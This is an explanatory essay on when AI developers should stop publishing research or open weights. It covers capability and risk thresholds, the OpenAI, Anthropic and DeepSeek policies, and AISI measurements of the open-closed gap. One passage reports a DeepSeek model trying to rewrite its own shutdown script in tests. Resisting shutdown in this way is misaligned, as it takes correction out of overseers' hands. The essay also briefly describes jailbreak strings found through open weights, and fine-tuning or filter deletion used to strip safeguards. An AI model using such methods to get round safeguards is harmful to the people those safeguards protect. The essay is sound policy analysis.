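# Choosing the capability threshold at which an AI developer stops publishing or releasing

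## What a developer can stop disclosing, and why the timing matters

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) decide how much of each model to share. They can publish the research behind it, give away the finished model for anyone to run, or keep the model on their own servers and let people use it over the internet. Some developers share widely while their systems are weak and plan to hold back once they become dangerous. The switch point is the level of capability at which such a developer changes from disclosing to withholding. A trigger is an observable result or event, such as a test score, that should show that the developer has reached the switch point.

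A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. The developer trains the model by running it on examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much cheaper round of training that adapts a finished model to a particular job, such as drafting legal documents. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or adding a filter that blocks dangerous answers. Capability evaluation means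 testing what a model can do, including things its developer would rather it could not, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

### Forms of disclosure and how far each is reversible

A developer makes several separate decisions about what to disclose, although people often speak of AI as either "open" or "closed". These decisions differ a good deal in what the developer can do afterwards.

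| What the developer discloses | What outsiders can do with it | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Learn the method and try to rebuild the system | Withhold later results |
| Training code without weights | Train their own version, if they have the data and the compute | Withhold later versions |
| Weights | Run, copy and fine-tune the model on their own machines | Offer a corrected version, which users may ignore |
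| Hosted access | Send requests, and sometimes fine-tune through the provider | Monitor use, change safeguards, cut off a user, withdraw the model |

Weights are the hardest case. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone who has a model's weights and architecture (the code that specifies its structure) needs only inference code to run it, which outsiders can easily write themselves. They can also leave out safety filters. Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights, came with one that a user could remove by deleting a single line of code. Fine-tuning can undo the model's training to refuse or add harmful abilities. A provider that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the data a customer submits, but nobody inspects fine-tuning on a private machine. Open weights can also help people attack other companies'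 models. The paper describes an attack in which researchers used the weights of open models to search for strings of characters that break down a model's refusals. The same strings then worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Sites that distribute models can take copies down, and Bengio and colleagues considered this a real barrier to casual misuse. Takedowns do little against a determined person who has already saved a copy.

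With hosted access, the provider can update filters, revoke access or shut the system down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists. OpenAI (2024) gave an example in a comment to a US government inquiry into open weights. Together with Microsoft, it had found and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using its models, and it argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. OpenAI has a commercial reason to make this point because it sells hosted access, but the point seems right. These controls affect only future use, though. A provider cannot recall an answer it has already given, and a rival can collect answers and train a model to imitate them, a technique called distillation.

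A developer cannot take back a published method either, although the consequences arrive more slowly. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, argued for judging papers, data and code separately, and thought papers and data less dangerous to share than code because it is hard to reconstruct a working system from them. The cost of training gives some further protection, but this protection shrinks as costs fall. Seger and colleagues cited estimates that GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million to train, and that by September 2022 an equally powerful model would have cost about $450,000. A method that only a handful of companies can afford to use in the year it is published may be affordable for many more a few years later, when the developer can no longer control who uses it.

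A developer can also give weights only to selected researchers, a middle course between hosted access and open weights. Meta tried this with its LLaMA model in 2023, and someone leaked the weights to the public within about a week. How well withholding works therefore depends on how secure the files are.

### Bostrom's argument for openness now and restriction later

The idea of changing policy partway can be traced fairly precisely to a technical report by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He circulated it in 2016 and published it in a journal as *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Bostrom knew of no earlier academic work that addressed the subject directly. He used "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific insights.

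Bostrom found the short-term case for openness fairly simple. Software and ideas are non-rival goods, meaning one person's use of them leaves no less for anyone else, so giving them away spreads existing techniques at little cost. The longer-term case is less clear, because a company that cannot profit from its ideas may invest less in finding new ones. Bostrom's best guess was still that a developer who was more open about basic research would speed progress somewhat, and that faster progress would do more good than harm in the near and medium term.

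In his long-term analysis, Bostrom asked how openness would affect two problems posed by AI at or above human level: getting such systems to do what their designers intend (the control problem) and getting the people who hold them to use them for the common good (the political problem). The main worry is that openness would make the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, only compute and data still separate them, and more of them will be near the front. Suppose that making a system safe takes six months after everything else is finished. A developer with a comfortable lead can take that time, but one with rivals close behind would lose the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will skip the safety work. The same problem arises if a safety method makes the system slower or weaker.

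But openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, and it lets outsiders work on safety. Bostrom thought developers were more likely to deceive themselves about safety than about capability, because capability is tested against reality more often. He judged that the closer race was, on balance, bad for humanity's long-run survival, though he called the whole analysis tentative.

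Bostrom reasoned that if dangerous AI is a long way off, whatever a developer publishes today will have spread by other routes before the final stage, so publishing it does not make the final race more competitive. A project might therefore get the early benefits of openness and avoid its later drawbacks, provided it can start open and become closed "at the appropriate time". He did not specify what level of capability would mark that time.

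Bostrom saw two difficulties with starting open and keeping the right to close later. A developer that keeps that right cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons to favour openness. And if it is easier to go from closed to open than the reverse, as he suggested in a footnote, a developer that starts open gives up a valuable option. Habits and public commitments can make it hard to stop being open.

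The case for early openness depends heavily on how far off the dangerous stage is. A technique published ten years ahead has plenty of time to spread anyway, while one published six months ahead may be exactly what lets a rival catch up. The developer therefore needs to know roughly how far off the danger is, both to say that openness still does little harm and to choose the switch point. Bostrom's definition of openness also leaves out weights, which raise the more immediate problem of misuse by people who aren't in a race to develop AI.

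### Plans to restrict without a stated level

OpenAI, which had made openness part of its public identity at its founding, included a version of this plan in its 2018 charter, when it was still publishing most of its research. It wrote that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. OpenAI did not specify the level of capability at which this would happen or a test that would reveal it, so outsiders have no way to check whether that point has been reached. The charter is more specific about when OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. A typical triggering condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". That condition is rough,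 but an outsider could at least argue about whether it had been met.

OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), wrote in *Our principles* that there may be periods when the company has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". He again did not say what would cause such a period.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for releasing its weights, published a more concrete policy in December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but set out conditions under which its most capable future models would face stricter review. Hosted service and open weights need separate approvals. The policy's status is uncertain. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the document, posted on 3 December, had disappeared from DeepSeek's website a day later, though users' saved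 copies were still circulating.

A developer needs to define the switch point precisely enough that informed people would mostly agree on whether a given model has passed it. Developers have little existing guidance to draw on, since *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for when developers should release advanced models openly. The developer also needs a way to detect when a model has passed the switch point. Seger and colleagues warned that it is hard to know when a model has crossed a critical line, and that developers have sometimes discovered abilities only after putting a model into use. Bengio and colleagues reported that by 2026 it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release can miss dangerous abilities.

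A developer must also detect a problem early enough to act, and how early depends on what it is disclosing. A provider of hosted access can discover a problem after launch and still limit the harm. With open weights, the developer has to detect it before release, because the weights can't be recalled afterwards. With methods, it has to act even earlier, because a paper contributes to models that other people have yet to build. A single threshold for all three would probably come too late for methods or needlessly early for hosted access.

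### Stopping too late and stopping too early

A developer that stops too late has made a dangerous ability permanently available. If it released weights, people with bad intentions can use them without supervision for as long as they have a computer to run them on. The remaining option is to make society harder to hurt, for example by giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to AI for their defences or by improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, as OpenAI suggested in a 2024 comment. Such work takes time, and much of the burden falls on people who had no part in the decision. If the developer published a method, the loss is the one Bostrom described, a lead that would have allowed someone to pause.

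The harm from stopping too early is harder to see. Bengio and colleagues listed what open weights make possible: groups without the money to train a leading model can study one and build on it, speakers of languages that companies neglect can adapt it, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Outside researchers can also look for flaws. A developer that withholds a harmless model prevents all of this and leaves control over the technology with fewer companies. Altman has since called OpenAI's nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, "a misplaced worry". According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it recommended building the capacity to monitor models and to act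 later. Caution is especially expensive for small developers. OpenAI argued that assessing a cheap model for catastrophic risks could use a substantial part of its training budget.

A developer can release a withheld model later but cannot retrieve a released one, which is a reason to wait when in doubt. Seger and colleagues came close to this advice when they recommended keeping some highly capable models closed "at least initially". But some doubt always remains, so a developer that waited for certainty would release nothing. Bengio and colleagues describe governments as facing much the same choice, which they call the evidence dilemma: acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed.

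Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and B the benefit forgone by withholding a safe one. Releasing has an expected loss of pL and withholding an expected loss of (1 − p)B, so withholding is better when p exceeds B/(B + L). If L is 99 times as large as B, the developer should withhold the model when the chance of danger is above 1%. Hosted access makes L smaller, because the provider can step in. If L is then only nine times B, the threshold rises to 10%, so the same evidence could justify offering a model through hosted access but not releasing it openly. Nobody knows L nearly this precisely, and p has to be estimated from tests that can miss dangerous capabilities.

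## Defining the switch point by a dangerous capability

A developer can define its switch point as a risk threshold or a capability threshold, terms used in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be, which correspond to the probability and loss in the calculation above. A capability threshold is a stated model ability at which the developer has to act, for example by adding safeguards or withholding the model.

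### Using a risk limit to set a capability limit

Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. Under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI risk threshold might cap how much a model may raise the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

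Koessler and colleagues favor risk thresholds because such thresholds concern harm itself. A developer can measure the risk from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, so it does not unwittingly accept far more risk in one area than in the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the developer to decide, once the model is finished, that whatever risk it poses must be acceptable. But nobody can yet reliably estimate the risk from an AI model, and a company that needs a low estimate to release a model has a reason to produce one.

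Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, but they are an imperfect proxy for it. How much harm a capability leads to also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both risk and capability thresholds. The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model of how capabilities could lead to harm, and uses it to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the developer mainly relies on when deciding about a particular AI model, though it considers the risk limit too. Koessler and colleagues also thought regulators had more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

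This seems a sensible division of labour, but it still involves guesswork, because someone has to estimate the risk when setting the capability threshold and again whenever attackers or defences change. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies mostly skipped this estimate. They asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict.

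### If-then commitments and tripwires

A capability threshold is of little use unless the developer says what it will do when a model reaches it. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped the AI evaluation non-profit METR develop this idea in 2023, described a general form of it, the if-then commitment, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. A developer promises to have risk mitigations Y in place if a model has capability X, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, and to delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare the mitigations. People who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on such a promise, because a developer whose models never reach the tripwire has to do little beyond testing them.

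In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he suggests provisionally that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10%. Once a model has this ability, the developer could deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice, and would have to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that couldn't do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

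Open weights can't meet the first condition if users can remove the safeguards. Karnofsky therefore saw a case for a rule against publishing the weights of any model past the tripwire. He did not endorse the rule, because open models have especially large potential benefits. He thought some risks might justify tighter safeguards on a company's own service without justifying the loss of open weights altogether.

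In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed criteria for choosing tripwires. The capability should create a plausible threat that takes difficult preparation to contain, and it should have some prospect of arriving fairly soon. The potential damage should be very high even after people have had a chance to respond, meaning a nontrivial probability of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial probability of one costing more than $10 billion. Skill at fraud might not meet this last criterion, since banks could improve their detection after the first incidents.

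His six candidates, all of them preliminary, were the abilities to:

- advise a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction;
- help a moderately resourced state programme deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind;
- make professional persuasion dramatically more effective per dollar;
- greatly strengthen the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state;
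- greatly speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws;
- automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

The dollar figures work as a rough risk threshold behind the tripwires, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

### What company thresholds require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) both follow the if-then pattern to some extent. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current policy in December. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025 and has two levels, High and Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the reason was that the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Two weeks after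 the announcement, OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds to assess a new model.

| Area | Policy and level | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic, known weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Safeguards and security; no ban on release |
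| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Safeguards over more kinds of use; no ban on release |
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards before outside release |
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole production cycle without people | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
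| Cyberattack | Anthropic | No threshold | None stated |
| Cyberattack | OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets | Safeguards before outside release and large-scale internal use |
| Cyberattack | OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carry out novel attacks from a general instruction | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
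| AI research | Anthropic | Replace all the company's research staff at competitive cost, or plausibly account for a doubling in the pace of AI progress | Security, monitoring and a published risk assessment; delay promised only in certain competitive situations |
| AI research | OpenAI, High | Match the effect of giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls |
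| AI research | OpenAI, Critical | Outperform human research scientists, or produce a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Crossing one of Anthropic's thresholds does not by itself commit the company to withholding a model. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer past a threshold make a strong argument that catastrophic risk remains low, but says it cannot commit to following its own recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models past the AI-research threshold. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it would wait until it could make a strong safety argument or no longer believed it had that lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it would wait until it matched those measures. Anthropic says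 it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a serious argument, and Bostrom made much the same one about close races. But the change means that when outsiders learn that a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic announced for AI research in November 2026, they still cannot tell whether the company will release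 it.

OpenAI's highest capability level, Critical, requires it to "halt further development", but only until it has specified safeguards that it considers adequate. Astra was the first model to reach this level. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), it found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them together to run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded on 1 September 2026 that Astra met the Critical threshold for cyberattack. It had already delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and it now judged the remaining risk acceptable. It released Astra two days later, describing it in its *Safety overview* (2026) as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. Only a small group of testers initially had access for advanced cybersecurity work. The threshold therefore changed the timing and terms of hosted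 access to Astra but did not prevent it.

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024 and since revised, had a biology threshold for models capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats", compared with other means. Under that version, the company would choose safeguards case by case. If a model reached the warning level before suitable safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would put deployment or development on hold, or add further protocols such as more precise tests. This threshold too was a requirement for safeguards, with a pause as one possible response.

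The same policies come much closer to banning open weights. OpenAI requires security controls at the High level in all three areas, and Anthropic's recommended safety argument has to cover people who steal the weights as well as people who use the product. A developer that published the weights would be giving everyone what those controls protect. So a single threshold can permit hosted access and, in effect, rule out open weights, even if the developer wasn't considering openness when writing it.

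### One risk limit, two switch points

An invented example shows how this works in numbers. Suppose that twenty groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. That gives 0.02 expected successful attacks a year. A new model raises each group's chance to 1%, so the expected number rises to 0.2. The model therefore adds

20 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 0.18 attacks a year.

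If the developer publishes the weights, its own safeguards offer no protection and all 0.18 added attacks a year remain. If it offers hosted access with safeguards that stop 95% of them, that leaves 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.009. With a risk threshold of 0.01 added attacks a year, the developer may offer hosted access but may not publish the weights.

The developer can also work backwards from the limit to a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues suggest. With open weights, the added risk reaches 0.01 a year once the model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.15%. With hosted access, it reaches that level only once the model raises the chance to 1.1%. A developer could host a model that falls between those two thresholds but should not release its weights. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks open weights and hosted access need different thresholds,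 and the arithmetic supports him. DeepSeek's separate approvals for the two reflect the same idea.

Karnofsky's point about the benefits of open models favors publishing. Someone who thinks those benefits are very large could accept a higher risk limit for open weights than for hosted access. In this example, though, the limit would have to be at least 18 times higher before the developer could publish.

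The decision against publishing is much more secure than the decision to offer hosted access. It would hold even if the estimate of 20 groups a year were far too high, because open weights would still add 0.045 attacks a year, well over the limit, if only five groups made an attempt. The decision to offer hosted access would be reversed if there were 23 groups instead of 20. It also depends on the safeguards stopping at least 94.4% of the added attacks. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get round its cyber restrictions. This doesn't translate directly into attacks prevented, since OpenAI has further filters behind the refusals and an attacker can keep trying. But if 91.5% were the share of attacks stopped, about 0.015 a year would remain, and hosted access would also exceed the limit.

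The example also treats each year separately. With hosted access the provider can still intervene later, but with open weights the extra risk continues until defences catch up. If nothing else changed, 0.18 expected attacks a year would add up to 1.8 over ten years. More groups might also attempt an attack once they could run the model without anyone watching.

### Testing the phrase "significantly help"

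The model in the example multiplies each group's chance of success by ten, yet 99 attempts in 100 still fail. Two evaluators who agree on the evidence could reasonably disagree about whether the model "significantly helps". "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" and "significantly enabling" have the same problem. Karnofsky criticised wording of this kind in the companies' early policies. He thought it did little harm while models were failing easy tests, because a model that couldn't answer basic questions was far from the threshold on almost any reading. Once models pass those tests, the developer needs harder ones, and a vague threshold gives little guidance on how hard they should be. He suggested describing a "limit eval" alongside each tripwire, meaning the hardest relevant test that a developer could run in practice.

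Karnofsky's figure of 10% removes the ambiguity. A rule that banned open weights only past that tripwire would let the developer publish a model at 1%, even though publishing it would exceed the risk limit 18 times over. The 10% figure describes how useful the model is to one attacker and leaves out how many attackers there are. With a limit of 0.01 added attacks a year, a 10% tripwire would be about right if one group made an attempt every ten years. A numerical threshold can therefore be clear but set at the wrong level, unless the developer has tied it to an estimate of the threat.

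The phrase also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date keeps the baseline from rising with each new model, so a series of small improvements can still add up to crossing the threshold. But a new model could then cross the threshold while offering attackers nothing they couldn't already download.

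Anthropic's experience with its AI-research threshold suggests that even a numerical threshold requires judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had reached an earlier version of this threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its new policy that month described AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean either twice the progress in capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers, which are quite different, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the first. If developers normally increase both compute and the efficiency of their methods threefold in a year, models improve as if compute had grown ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold increase. In July Anthropic revised the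 threshold again to exclude a case in which AI speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows. Someone still has to judge whether automation could plausibly explain the doubling, and Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

One argument for leaving room for judgement is that tests specified in advance might miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold they represent. Anthropic stopped relying on such tests in 2024, partly for these reasons. They are good reasons not to write a particular test into a policy, but weaker reasons to leave out who the attacker is, what the comparison is, and how large a change in the chance of success counts. A developer could state those three things and choose the tests later.

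The safeguard requirements in these policies need the same treatment. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This risk threshold is incomplete because it specifies a severity but no probability. In the example, the decision on hosted access depended on whether safeguards stopped 95% or 91.5% of the added attacks, and a developer could call either figure sufficient.

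### Removing the capability instead

A developer that wants to publish its weights can also try to keep the dangerous capability out of the model, for example by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. Suppose a developer's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test, and its new model would score 90% with the full training data but scores 80% without the cyberattack material.

This approach is attractive for open weights because a user who can delete a filter can't simply switch on knowledge the model never acquired. In this invented case, though, the removal takes only 10 percentage points off what would have been a 60-point rise from one model to the next. A real developer could run into the same limit, because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill, which the developer has good reason to keep. The score is also not enough to judge whether the model is safe to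 publish. A fall from 90% to 80% could bring a model below a capability threshold or leave it well above, depending on how much an attacker gains at each level.

Karnofsky listed several difficulties with removing data on chemical and biological weapons, and they also apply to cyberattack. It is hard to find all the relevant material, and removing it may weaken the model's legitimate abilities in the same field. The developer also has to finish the removal before training starts, because another training run to remove what it missed would be very expensive. With open weights, users can also fine-tune the model on the removed material. A developer that relies on removal should therefore fine-tune a copy on that material before release and compare the copy's abilities with the threshold for open weights.

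## Defining the switch point by what others can already obtain

A relative threshold sets the switch point by comparing the developer's model with models that others can already obtain. The developer may publish a model that adds little to what is available but must hold back one that is clearly ahead. A threshold with a fixed baseline can stop a developer from publishing a model that gives attackers nothing they couldn't already download. Running two models on the same tests is also easier than estimating how many attacks either would cause.

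### Marginal risk

A relative threshold is based on marginal risk, the harm, large or small, that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied the concept to open weights, comparing them with closed models and with older technology such as web search.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for assessing the risk of publishing a model's weights. The assessor first specifies the threat, then works out how much of it exists without open models and what defences already limit it. The fourth step is to show what publishing the weights would add to the threat, and the fifth is to ask how hard it would be to defend against that addition. Finally, the assessor states the assumptions and uncertainties.

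When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, they found that most had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Researchers who seemed to disagree about the danger had often examined different steps. There was too little evidence to say how much open models added to the risk. Their method has lasted better than their findings about particular threats, which date from February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model. They expected the risk to change as models and defences did.

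The choice of comparison can reverse a decision. In the invented example of twenty groups of attackers, a new model raised each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, and publishing its weights added 0.18 attacks a year. Suppose the groups can already download a model that raises their chance to 0.96%. Publishing the new one then adds only

20 × (0.01 − 0.0096) = 0.008 attacks a year.

The risk from publishing is now below the limit of 0.01, so the developer may publish a model that it previously had to withhold. The model is as useful to attackers as before, but they need it less because of what they can already obtain elsewhere.

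### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek built its December 2026 policy, whose status remains uncertain, around this kind of comparison.

DeepSeek approves hosted access and open weights separately because the safety filters on its servers do not come with the weights (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). It therefore leaves those filters out when it tests any model it might publish. In Concordia AI tests reported by ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

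It then grades the model separately in four areas: cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area it compares the model with the strongest one anyone can download and with the leading closed models available through hosted access. It ignores overall rankings because a model that is unremarkable in general could still be the most dangerous in one area.

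| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model but below the closed frontier | An analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, strict mitigations, consideration of a phased release, and approval from its ethics committee |
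| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | A red-line analysis that documents a safety margin, and approval from the ethics committee |

Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on a set of hacking tests and the best closed model scores 85. A new model that scores 70 is L2 for cyberattack, even if it is L1 in the other three areas. If it scored 86, it would be L3, and DeepSeek could publish the weights only after documenting that the remaining risk was a safe distance below the red line, the critical level of risk that a model must stay below.

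The policy therefore combines a relative threshold, which determines how much scrutiny a model gets, with an absolute red line, which determines whether DeepSeek may publish the most capable models. DeepSeek also says it will not go ahead with any release whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable, according to 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026).

L1, the most lenient tier, compares what models can do but does not account for how cheaply and easily people can run them. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running its open model Kimi K3, while the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models runs on one. If K3 were the strongest open model, a slightly weaker model that ran on a single processor would count as L1. Yet publishing it would give its capabilities to many people who could download K3 but not run it.

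Measurement errors affect the two comparisons differently. DeepSeek can run an open reference model on its own machines without anyone else's filters, but it has to test closed models through their providers, whose safeguards may block some tasks. Blocked tasks would make the closed frontier look weaker than it is and push DeepSeek's own model into L3 too early, which is a cautious error. Underestimating DeepSeek's own model is more dangerous, because the model could then be classified as L1.

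ChinaTechNews reported that DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. An outsider could therefore accept every test result and still be unable to tell whether the margin was large enough. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and invites outside experts when needed. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

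A model's tier can also change without any change to the model. If DeepSeek holds back an L2 model and another company then publishes a stronger one, DeepSeek's model becomes L1. A relative threshold usually leads a developer to delay publication, so its effect depends on how long the delay lasts and what happens during it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has measured how many months open models trail closed ones in cyberattack capability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

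AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The institute also ran models on simulated company networks. On one that requires a chain of 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks, and they lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

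The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far through the network as GLM-5.2, but an attacker could run it more than 38 times for the price of one GLM-5.2 run.

These figures measure how long open developers took to catch up with closed models from late 2025 and early 2026, and the time needed to match later models could differ. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and the institute said it could not tell from its results whether open models would repeat them. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag. The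 cyber tests did not measure biological capability, although AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to give a similar gap of four to eight months for general AI performance.

Under DeepSeek's policy, the gap determines how wide L2 is. If open models caught up completely, L2 would disappear, and any model at least as good as the best open one would need a documented safety margin.

### Whom withholding delays

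AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, but some attackers can get a comparable model sooner than the gap suggests, and some defenders have to wait longer. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this problem mathematically with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders, including many small organisations and software maintainers, often lack the sophisticated adversaries' options.

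If the developer withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at a rate λS and defenders at a rate λD, and the average wait is one divided by the rate. Commey's illustrative starting values give an average wait of 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders. With those values, an adversary has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within one year, and a defender has a 50% chance.

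Publishing the weights at the outset raises both figures to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the sophisticated adversary and 50 for the defender. An opportunistic attacker who would never have found a substitute gains 100 points. Withholding can therefore put defenders at a disadvantage against the strongest attackers and still be right, because it keeps the model from many weaker ones.

In the simplest version of the model, there can be a rate of adversary substitution above which release beats control. Let H be the total harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the first day. Let G be the value of everything else that release changes: better defences and wider use, minus opportunistic misuse and the cost of being unable to recall the weights. The calculation gives less weight to later harms and benefits, at a discount rate ρ. If the developer withholds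 the model, a share λS/(λS + ρ) of H happens anyway, because adversaries eventually find a substitute. Release is better when that share exceeds

θ = (H − G)/H,

which puts the threshold at

λS* = ρθ/(1 − θ).

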